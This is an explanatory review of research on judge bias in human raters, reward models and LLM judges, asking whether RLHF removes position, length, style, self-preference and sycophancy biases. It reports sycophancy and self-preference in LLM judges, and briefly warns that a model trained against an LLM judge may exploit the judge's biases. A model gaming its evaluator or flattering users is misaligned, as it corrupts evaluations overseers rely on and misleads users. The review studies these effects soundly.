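# Does RLHF Remove Judge Bias? Human Raters, Reward Models and Language Models as Judges

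## What are judge bias and RLHF, and what is claimed about them?

Large language models answer questions in free text, and most of those answers can't be marked against an answer key, so a person or a model has to judge them. Developers use these judgements to compare models and to train new ones. The usual way to train on them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and a model learns to write the kind that people prefer.

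People and models that judge answers respond to things that should not count, such as the order of the answers, their length and how confident they sound. Researchers call these effects judge bias. A common claim is that RLHF does not remove them, because the people who rate the answers have the same biases and a language model is probabilistic.

### Raters, reward models and LLM judges

A rater is a person who compares or scores answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors for this work. OpenAI used their ratings to train InstructGPT, and later RLHF projects followed the same method.

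Developers train a reward model on raters' comparisons between answers. Given a prompt and one answer, it outputs a single number, which is higher for answers like those raters chose.

An LLM judge is an ordinary language model, with no special training, that is prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* as a substitute for human raters, who are slow and expensive. Their pairwise prompt first instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the answers' order, their length and the assistants' names. The user's question and the answers from "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" follow. The model must write a short explanation and end with A, B, or C for a tie.

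In one of their cases, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan. One answer came from GPT-3.5 and the other from Vicuna-13B, a chatbot the researchers had trained themselves. In the prompt, they explicitly told GPT-4 not to let the order of the answers matter. With the GPT-3.5 answer first, GPT-4 chose it as the more detailed one because it covered dress code and language. When the researchers swapped the answers and ran the prompt again, GPT-4 chose the Vicuna answer, also for its detail, and cited the advice on titles and eye contact. Each explanation is plausible on its own.

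### What counts as a bias

Judge bias is a systematic effect on verdicts from something that should not count. It differs from noise, the variation between repeated verdicts on the same input, because noise averages out. It also differs from plain error. A judge that cannot do algebra, for example, will grade algebra badly without favouring anything. For this reason, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which sorts 12 kinds of bias into four categories, measures bias only on cases that the judge had judged correctly at first.

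Five biases matter most for the claim about RLHF.

Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair in both orders to three judges of the time. GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the swap in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. This is a hard test, because even people sometimes cannot tell such answers apart. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases, but this fell to 11% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so much of its apparent preference for first place was due to the label "Assistant A".

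Verbosity bias is favouring a longer answer that is no better. To test for it, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and put the reworded items in front of the originals. This made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed the test on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two.

Style bias is the tendency to favour formatting, tone or polish over content. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes a typical form, in which judges give higher ratings to answers with a confident and authoritative tone even when the content is wrong.

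Self-preference is a judge rating its own answers higher than their quality warrants. It is hard to establish because a strong model's answers may really be better. Zheng and colleagues found that, compared with human raters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so they concluded that their data could not settle whether the judges showed self-preference. One later explanation, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) takes from earlier work, is that judges tend to favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. Familiar text here means text with low perplexity, which the judge model would have predicted with high probability.

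Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief when it is wrong. A sycophantic judge accepts a wrong answer because the prompt shows that the user believes it.

Researchers have listed many more judge biases than these. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), for instance, also includes authority bias, where a citation sways the verdict, and a bandwagon effect, where a reported majority opinion does. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work finding that fake references and rich formatting sway people too, and that reward models, like LLM judges, favour longer answers.

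All of these definitions depend on a standard for what should count, and researchers use different standards. Zheng and colleagues' test with padded lists uses quality: the longer answer adds no content, so it should not win. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) defines the judge's job as predicting which answer a human evaluator would prefer, and treats each bias as miscalibration on some identifiable group of answers. If a judge is 80% sure that people will prefer answers from its own model family, and people do so only 60% of the time, the judge has a family bias. This definition is precise and computable. But if people prefer padded answers, a judge that predicts this correctly has no verbosity bias under this definition, though it plainly has one by the standard of quality. A claim about whether judges inherit raters' biases has to use quality as the standard, because otherwise a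 bias that the judge shares with the raters would not count as a bias.

### How RLHF works

The process starts with a base model, which developers train only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Such a model continues text rather than answering questions as such. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to a prompt that breaks off after "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and other fragments that resemble a web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

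Developers next do instruction tuning, which continues the next-token training on examples of questions with good answers until the model reliably replies in that form. For InstructGPT, they used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations that the contractors wrote.

Then developers collect preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with the preferred one labeled. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this data set produced far more than 33,000 comparisons. Two contractors agreed on a comparison 72.6% of the time.

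The developers next fit a reward model to these labels. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the gap between two strengths fixes the odds of the preference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) is the score the reward model gives answer A. If both answers have the same score, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. The chance is about 73% if A scores one point higher and about 88% if it scores two points higher. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

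The labels record which answer won but not why. A win for accuracy and a win for length enter the formula in the same way, so the reward model can learn to favor whatever raters regularly reward. It also predicts their preferences imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of contractors they had trained on and 69.6% of those in the held-out group.

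Last comes the reinforcement learning itself. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers do not let this run freely. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model under enough pressure will move towards answers that score well without being good. So the objective includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

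maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Here β is the optimisation strength, so a larger β means a weaker KL penalty and more weight on reward. Lambert and many others instead use β for the weight of the penalty, which is the inverse. In the objective's exact solution, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

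Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective as RLHF but trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Here, "preference training" refers to both methods.

Two current practices make it harder to say what RLHF does. First, RLHF is now one component of what developers call post-training. The published recipe for Tülu 3, for example, uses about a million examples for instruction tuning, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. The finished model differs from the base model because of all these stages together, so a change in bias between them need not come from the preference pairs. Second, models now supply some of the feedback that people used to give. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* warns that when an LLM judge replaces the reward model, the model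 in training may learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of improving its answers.

### The claim in Gu and colleagues' survey

Gu and colleagues make the claim in a short paragraph on reliability in section 7.1 of the first version of *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (November 2024). They write that human and LLM judges both have biases, and that people may not give reliable answers either. They say the bias of an LLM judge is "more due to the fact that LLM is a probabilistic model". They also say that RLHF improves models by aligning them with human preferences, but that getting robust and consistent output from models after RLHF "remains an ongoing challenge".

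The paragraph's argument has gaps that are easy to miss. It says the bias is "more due to" probability, but not more than what. It mentions biased humans and training on human preferences, but never states that the humans' bias passes to the model through training, so the reader has to infer that step. Consistency also doesn't show that a judge is unbiased, since a judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

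In a later revision, Gu and colleagues trace the reliability problems of LLM judges not only to the models' probabilistic nature but also to their sensitivity to small differences in the input, under which they place position bias. They also change their account of overconfidence, a model's habit of scoring its own answers too generously. The first version attributed it to instruction-tuned models, while the revision attributes it particularly to models trained with RLHF and ties it to self-preference. The revision therefore treats RLHF as a possible cause of bias as well as the partly successful remedy described in the first version.

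Neither version of the survey tests these causes. Its experiments compare several finished models on several biases and test remedies, such as taking the majority of five verdicts. They show which models have which biases, but they do not follow one model through its training stages or trace any bias back to raters, so the causal statements rest on the authors' judgement.

Taken as a hypothesis, the claim has three parts, and each could be true while the others are false.

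1. *LLM judges are biased because they are probabilistic.* If so, the bias should shrink when the randomness does, for example when one averages many verdicts on the same pair.
2. *The bias comes from raters.* If so, it should be visible in the preference data, and a base model that has never met such data should lack it or have less of it.
3. *Preference training leaves the bias in place.* If so, the same model should show about the same bias before and after. Training could also fail this test in the other direction, by making the bias larger.

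Position bias shows that where a bias comes from and whether preference training reduces it are separate questions. Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias comes from the training data or from the model's architecture, which reads text strictly from left to right. If the architecture is the cause, the bias exists before raters compare any answers, and whether preference training then reduces it is still an open question.

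The phrase "removes bias" also needs defining, since it can refer to any of the three judges. It could mean that the raters stop being biased. RLHF itself doesn't change the raters. It uses their labels as given, so developers have to correct any bias through how they select and instruct raters or filter the labels. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

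The claim that RLHF removes judge bias could mean that the reward model is free of a bias that the raters had. Training would then have to separate quality from length or tone, even though the raters' labels mix them.

The claim could also mean that the trained language model is an unbiased judge when prompted to compare two answers. This is what most people who use LLM judges want to know, but it is the meaning furthest from what RLHF optimises. The procedure above rewards the model for writing answers that score well, not for judging others' answers fairly. After training, a model might tend to write long answers without particularly favouring them as a judge, or the reverse.

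Zheng and colleagues gave RLHF as a reason to trust LLM judges, arguing that models trained with it already align strongly with people. As evidence, they reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. When ties are included and those cases are counted as ties, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could stand in for the experts, but much weaker evidence that it was unbiased, because a judge that shared the experts' bias toward long or polished answers would agree with them more often.

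## Is a language model a biased judge because it is probabilistic?

A language model writes each token in two steps. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and then software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Both steps are probabilistic, but in different senses. The draw makes verdicts vary between runs. The probabilities come from training and stay the same for a given prompt, however often the software draws from them. Whether LLM judges are biased because they are probabilistic depends on which sense applies, and a small calculation is enough to separate the two.

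### Noise and offsets

Suppose a judge has to name the better of two answers. Its preference has log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that it picks the first answer divided by the chance that it picks the second. Split these into two parts:

log-odds of choosing the first answer = q + b.

The judge picks the first answer with probability σ(q + b), where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model, q is the quality gap as the judge assesses it (positive when the first answer looks better), and b is an offset for position. Swapping the answers changes the sign of q but leaves b the same.

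Suppose the second answer in a pair is somewhat better and the judge detects the difference, so that q = −0.4. Suppose also that b = 0.85, which would make the judge pick the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time. The log-odds of picking the first answer are then −0.4 + 0.85 = 0.45, so the judge picks the worse answer with probability 0.61.

The obvious response is to ask again and take a majority. That makes things worse:

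| Procedure | Chance that the better answer wins |
|---|---|
| One verdict, better answer second | 39% |
| Majority of 5 verdicts, same order | 30% |
| Majority of 101 verdicts, same order | 1% |
| One verdict, order chosen at random | 58% |
| Majority of 100 verdicts, 50 in each order | 96% |

Repeating the question in one order improves the estimate of what the judge tends to do in that order, and here it tends to pick the worse answer. Swapping the answers deals with the offset. With the better answer in first place, the log-odds are 0.4 + 0.85 = 1.25, so the judge picks it with probability 0.78. In the original order the probability was 0.39, and the average is 0.58. The better answer comes out ahead over the two orders however large b is, because the judge picks it from first place more often than it picks the worse answer from first place.

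If b is zero and everything else stays the same, the judge is still random, but it picks the better answer with probability 0.60 in either order. A majority of 101 verdicts is then right about 98% of the time. So a probabilistic judge can be unbiased, and its randomness averages out over many verdicts. A judge can also be biased without being random, like the one that always picks the longer answer.

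Many evaluators try to remove the randomness with the temperature setting. The software divides the log-odds by the temperature before it draws, so at temperature 1 the model's own probabilities apply, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token. (If the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, the division happens at every token, and the effect on the verdict is less simple.) In the example, temperature 0 turns a 61% chance of the wrong verdict into a certainty, and the verdict looks reliable because it never varies. Run in both orders, this judge picks the first answer each time, a contradiction that evaluators usually score as a tie. That score loses the judge's slight preference for the better answer, which the sampled verdicts favored 58 to 42. Raising the temperature shrinks the effect of the offset, but it also shrinks the effect of quality, so the verdicts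 approach 50-50.

The offset b covers only position bias. A bias toward long answers, or toward the judge's own answers, stays with the answer when the two answers swap positions. It is therefore part of q, and neither repeating the judgment nor swapping the order will remove it.

### How often judges disagree with themselves

Real judges are noisy, and some are very noisy. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose between two good answers to each of 29 questions, and repeated every comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same question. The figure was only about 3% on 14 of the questions but about 24% on the other 15, which were mostly in coding, writing and reasoning. The paired answers were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts on ordinary comparisons should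 be steadier. The order of the answers also changed at random between runs, so some of the variation may come from position rather than sampling.

At temperature zero the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At the normal setting, a majority of 11 runs was enough, on average, to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. But the 50-run verdict is only the one the judge reaches most often, and in the worked example it was wrong. Noise can't explain other results in the same study. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, and running one wording more often would not have exposed that. GPT-4o-mini also gave answer A the majority on 21 of the 29 questions, which the paper reports as a preference for the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A, as the paper acknowledges, so this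 could be self-preference.

Setting the temperature to zero should, in theory, remove all the noise. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this with four commercial models on Google's cloud platform, running each judge ten times on identical inputs. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. On the items where Gemini's verdict varied at all, it flipped about 40% of the time. Ayyagari did not isolate the causes, but they likely lie in the hardware and software that run the models. Rounding errors, for instance, depend on which other requests a processor is handling at the time.

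In a pilot in that study, the flip rate was 2.86% with the answers in one order and 2.89% with them swapped, so the amount of noise was nearly the same in both orders, at least for this pair of models, which clearly differed in strength. Over a whole benchmark, the noise also mostly cancelled. Gemini's top-ranked sets of models were identical in all ten runs, although the Sonnet judges' sets changed between runs. Changing the judge mattered more than running it again. Of 15 expected head-to-head results between the models, 12 held in every run with Gemini as judge, but only 8 held with every judge that evaluated them.

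None of this shows how much the noise reduces accuracy. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three open models on deciding whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles, a task with human labels to check against. It ran each judge three times and measured the judge's agreement with itself on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Llama 3.1 scored 0.33, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.63 and Qwen 3 scored 0.79. All three were less consistent on MT-Bench conversations, where Qwen 3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases.

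Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by between 1.2 and 2.5 percentage points, while turning sampling off lowered it slightly for every judge. Qwen 3, for example, averaged 79.4% in single runs, 80.6% with voting and 79.2% without sampling. This fits the arithmetic above, since voting cancels noise, whereas greedy decoding only makes its effect the same on every run. Even with voting, the best judge was wrong about a fifth of the time, and it was too consistent for sampling noise to explain much of that. Some of it will be plain error, and some may be mistakes in the human labels. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore scores each answer three times and reports a judge's self-consistency separately from its agreement with people.

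Researchers can sometimes tell from the verdicts alone that a judge has an offset as well as noise. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) considers a judge that has no position bias and picks the answer it prefers with probability p, independently each time. When shown a pair in both orders, this judge names different winners if it picks each answer once, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). That probability is never more than 50%, so a higher reversal rate means that the order is affecting the verdicts. A pair reverses more than half the time exactly when the offset b is larger than the quality gap q. The judge in the worked example would reverse 56% of the time.

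They applied this test to judges from four families of open models, comparing answers to 194 prompts. The panel reversed on 55.4% of pairs. Gemma 2 reversed on 78.8%, the rate expected from a judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time. Yi 1.5 reversed on 53.4%. Llama 3.1 (47.3%) and Qwen 2.5 (42.1%) fell below the limit, where the test can't distinguish noise from a mild offset.

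### Preferences for the label

Sampling can't cause these offsets, so something in the model must. One possible cause is the verdict token. A judge typically ends with a letter such as "A" or "B", and a next-token model may give one letter a higher probability before the content of the answers has any effect.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured a prior of this sort in GPT-3, which was then a base model with no preference training. The prompt contained a few film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by the text "N/A" for GPT-3 to label. That text contains nothing to judge, so q is zero and the two labels should be equally likely. GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, which is an offset of about 0.48 in log-odds, with no contribution from q. Rescaling the model's output so that "N/A" scored evenly, and applying the same correction to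 real inputs, raised average accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points on some tasks.

The correction is an intervention, so it is good evidence that the offsets were causing mistakes. Their source is less certain. Part of the offset depended on the examples in the prompt, because GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent there or came last. Another part seemed to come from pre-training. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 topics, it chose labels that are common words more often than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.67 between a label's pre-training frequency and how often the model predicted it. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), calls this token bias and lists it among the biases of LLM judges. However, the experiment didn't retrain GPT-3 on text with different word frequencies, so it doesn't establish that pre-training frequency caused the bias.

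In a multiple-choice question or a judging prompt, an option's label and position usually go together, since the first option is also option A. Chujie Zheng and colleagues separated the two effects in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), a study of 20 models on three benchmarks. When they removed the letters and had the models select an option by its content, most of the preference for particular options disappeared. The letter was therefore the main cause, and position had a smaller and less regular effect. To correct the bias, they estimate the model's prior for each letter by rearranging the options on a small sample of questions, then divide that prior out of the predictions on the rest.

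Removing the letters is also an intervention, so this evidence is causal, but it concerns exam questions. For judges, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that Claude-v1 mostly stopped favouring the first answer once they renamed the assistants. This is strong evidence, but only for one judge from 2023. More recent measurements of position bias mostly report a single number for b, which is the sum of a preference for the label "A" and a preference for first place. Calling the first answer "B" in half the runs would separate the two preferences, because swapping the labels reverses only the label's contribution to b.

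### Preferences for likely text

A language model can compute a probability for any text, including an answer it is judging. One hypothesis is that judges favour answers to which they assign high probability (low perplexity). Models tend to assign high probability to their own answers, so this preference would produce self-preference even in a judge that could not recognise its own work.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested for self-preference on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. They used eight of those models as judges and averaged over both answer orders to remove the effect of position. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer to another model's, and 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's answer. The difference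 of 0.52 is their measure of self-preference, and GPT-4's was the largest of the eight. Most of the rest were near zero, and three were slightly negative.

This measure counts the human verdict as correct. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs in this comparison, so some of the 278 losses could be mistakes by the human voters, and each mistake would make GPT-4 look more biased than it is.

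To look for the cause, Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity, and compared each judge's choices with people's. Four small open models favoured the lower-perplexity, or more predictable, answer clearly more than people did. When answers were equally predictable, these four showed no visible preference for their own over other models', as the hypothesis predicts. But the evidence is correlational, and predictable answers may differ from unpredictable ones in many other ways. The analysis also had to leave out GPT-4, the judge with the most self-preference, because its perplexities were not available.

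Awuni and colleagues extended the test to model families in 2026. For each family's answers, they compared the support from the same family's judge with the support from the other three judges. Because the answers stay fixed and only the judge changes, a strong family can't look biased just by writing good answers. The more natural measure, how much a judge favours its own family over others, mostly reflected which family was better, and it made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi neutral. On the corrected measure, all four judges favoured their own family, by 6.7 percentage points on average. A pair counts as a tie here if the judge's verdict reverses when the answers are swapped, so position bias hides some of the effect. On the pairs where judges were consistent, the effect was 21.1 points, although those pairs are not a representative sample.

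The researchers also recorded the probability each judge assigned to each answer. Text from the judge's own model family was about twice as probable per token as text from other families. When they added this measure to a regression that already controlled for quality, length and style, the coefficient for being in the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. They do not conclude that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because coefficients in such regressions can shift for technical reasons, and some common factor could make text from the same family both easier to predict and more appealing.

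Other results from 2026 also suggest that familiarity explains at most part of self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges to check answers against separate yes-or-no criteria, and counted how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met. On LiveCodeBench, where running the code shows whether it is correct, most judges passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models. The ratio for Llama 4 Maverick was 1.34, but it was 0.71 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where Maverick was stricter with its own answers than with others. A judge's own text should be familiar to it in both settings, so familiarity alone does not easily explain the reversal. (HealthBench has no answer key, though, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges, including Maverick, and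 this understates self-preference.) Judges may be lenient in coding because a model that misreads a task when it writes the code will often misread it again when it grades the code. This would not require the judge to prefer its own style.

*Fairness or Fluency?*, a study of language bias, also found a preference that perplexity does not explain. The judges' preferences correlated only weakly with perplexity, at around −0.3 to −0.4. At equal perplexity, a judge was still more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

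*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) comes closest to a controlled experiment. Its judges scored identical content labeled as either their own or another model's, and the scores changed with the label. Because the content was identical, the label caused the change, and familiarity can't explain it. In a separate experiment, the judges evaluated selections instead of text they had written, which removed their writing style from the comparison. Any preference for their own selections was no longer significant after controls for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judge.

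It seems likely that judges favour probable text to some extent and that this contributes to self-preference, but the evidence is correlational. Awuni and colleagues describe an experiment that would settle the question by changing how predictable an answer is while holding its quality fixed.

### How the architecture treats position

The remaining mechanism is causal attention, which Lianmin Zheng and colleagues suspected when they first reported position bias. Almost all language models are transformers, networks in which each layer updates every token's representation by mixing in the representations of other tokens, a process called attention. In a causal transformer, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

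A toy case with three tokens shows why that matters. Suppose each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token. After one layer, the third token's representation draws a third of its content from each token. The second layer mixes the three representations equally again, but the second token's is now half made of the first token, and the third token's is one third made of it. The third token's representation therefore becomes 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. After a third layer, the shares are 79%, 18% and 4%. The first token's share grows with each layer, regardless of its content, because it reaches the third token both directly and through the tokens in between.

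Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that in a network made only of causal attention layers with bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. Restricting each token to a window of recent ones slows this but doesn't stop it.

Position encodings, which mark where each token is, have the opposite effect. The common encodings weaken attention between distant tokens. The researchers find that when an encoding makes attention fall off exponentially with distance at a rate m, the attention accumulated over t layers peaks about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. A steeper fall-off brings the peak closer, and doubling the number of layers puts it twice as far back, towards the beginning. Rotary encoding, which most current models use, behaves similarly but with a gentler fall-off.

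They then tested the theory by training small networks. Each network received a list of eight labelled items followed by a query item, and had to give the label of the matching item. The match was equally likely to be in any position, so the training data did not favour any position. To test for a preference, the researchers swapped the positions of the correct item and a competing one while keeping the content the same. Accuracy was higher when the correct item came earlier. This advantage grew with the number of layers under every encoding they tried, though encodings that favour nearby tokens reduced it.

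This is causal evidence, which is rare in this literature, because the researchers built the networks themselves, kept position bias out of the data and varied the architecture. Data can create position effects too. When the researchers trained networks on lists where the match was always first or last, the ones with position encodings learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle. Full-sized language models show the same U-shaped pattern on long inputs. In the researchers' experiments, the U-shape appeared only when the data had position bias. However, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, include residual connections, by which real transformers carry each token's previous representation forward into the next layer. They find that the drift to the first token is then no longer inevitable, and that causal attention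 and position encoding together often produce a U-shape from the architecture alone.

These results do not show that a judge will prefer the first answer. The networks were tiny, with only attention layers and a small classifier, and they looked up labels rather than comparing essays. In a typical judging prompt, the earliest tokens belong to the instructions and the user's question, so a bias towards the start of the text does not directly favour answer A. More attention may not help an answer either, since the judge may also pick up more of its faults. And the four families that Awuni and colleagues tested are all causal transformers with rotary encoding, yet Gemma reversed on nearly twice as many pairs as Qwen. Architecture can bias a model towards some positions, but training must determine much of how strong that bias is in a given judge.

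### The claim in the form that survives

Some of these offsets arise without training on human comparisons of answers. GPT-3 favoured certain labels as a base model, and the small networks favoured early positions after training on a lookup task. Biased raters may add to an offset that already exists.

Gu and colleagues attribute the reliability problems of LLM judges partly to the models' probabilistic nature. This explains why a judge can give different scores to the same input, although hardware effects also contribute a little at temperature zero. It explains bias only if "probabilistic" refers to the distribution the model has learned. An LLM judge's bias comes from the probabilities it learned in training and the architecture that computes them. Drawing a verdict at random from those probabilities adds noise but no bias.

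## Does RLHF correct the biases of human raters?

RLHF has no step that corrects the raters' biases. It fits the reward model to their choices, so whatever they tend to choose counts as the right answer. Suppose two answers are equally good but raters pick the more confident one 60% of the time. The reward model then fits the labels best if it scores the confident answer 0.41 points higher, because σ(0.41) = 0.60. Collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise without moving it towards zero.

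Some rater biases do not reach the reward model. If one rater likes long answers and another likes short ones, their labels partly cancel. If raters favour whichever answer comes first, and the software shows answers in random order, their preference adds noise to the labels without favouring any kind of answer, so a reward model that scores one answer at a time cannot learn it. A bias reaches the reward model when many raters share it and it concerns the answer itself, such as a preference for confidence, length or agreement.

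### Confidence, length and factual errors

A confident tone makes raters miss errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to make some answers cautious and others authoritative, and collected ratings on 1,500 answers in all. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

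Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive answers and narrowest for cautious ones. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), but that alone doesn't show that raters reward tone, since better answers may also sound more confident. The error counts are stronger evidence, though the people who supplied the reference labels knew what the study was testing.

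In a separate experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten error types lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. As an attention check, they also paired some answers with the wrong prompts. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though the wrong prompt doesn't make a claim less true. A bad overall impression seems to lower the ratings for specific qualities.

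Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how judges weigh length and polish against accuracy. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long, and were correct, factually wrong to various degrees, or full of an English learner's mistakes. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 experts (people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country), GPT-4 and Claude-1.

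Wu and Aji report Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings implies a win rate. The table converts some of these ratings into the correct answer's win rate, counting a tie as half a win.

| Correct answer against an answer with errors | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several major errors, both answers about 100 words | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Several major errors, correct answer half as long | 42% | 69% | 79% | 60% |
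| Several minor errors, correct answer half as long | 41% | 51% | 35% | 32% |

Crowdworkers preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one. Both models were better than the crowdworkers at penalising major errors, but they preferred long answers with several minor errors to short correct ones by about two to one. Some of the preference for length is legitimate, because a longer answer can be more useful and the models were prompted to consider the level of detail. The expert figures are rough, since the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

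### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in raters' labels. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public preference data set from Anthropic, on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a regression on these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen, and it was right on 71.3% of new pairs.

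Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features most predictive of which answer was preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Being truthful also raised that chance.

Sharma and colleagues also tested raters directly on 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and one that convincingly endorsed it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was hard, because they couldn't look anything up and each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Flattery can't explain their mistakes, since the crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions. They failed to recognise a falsehood, but a reward model trained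 on their labels would still learn to reward agreement with it.

Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) had a language model grade both how much each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In hh-rlhf, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, and the two answers were equally agreeable in the rest. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

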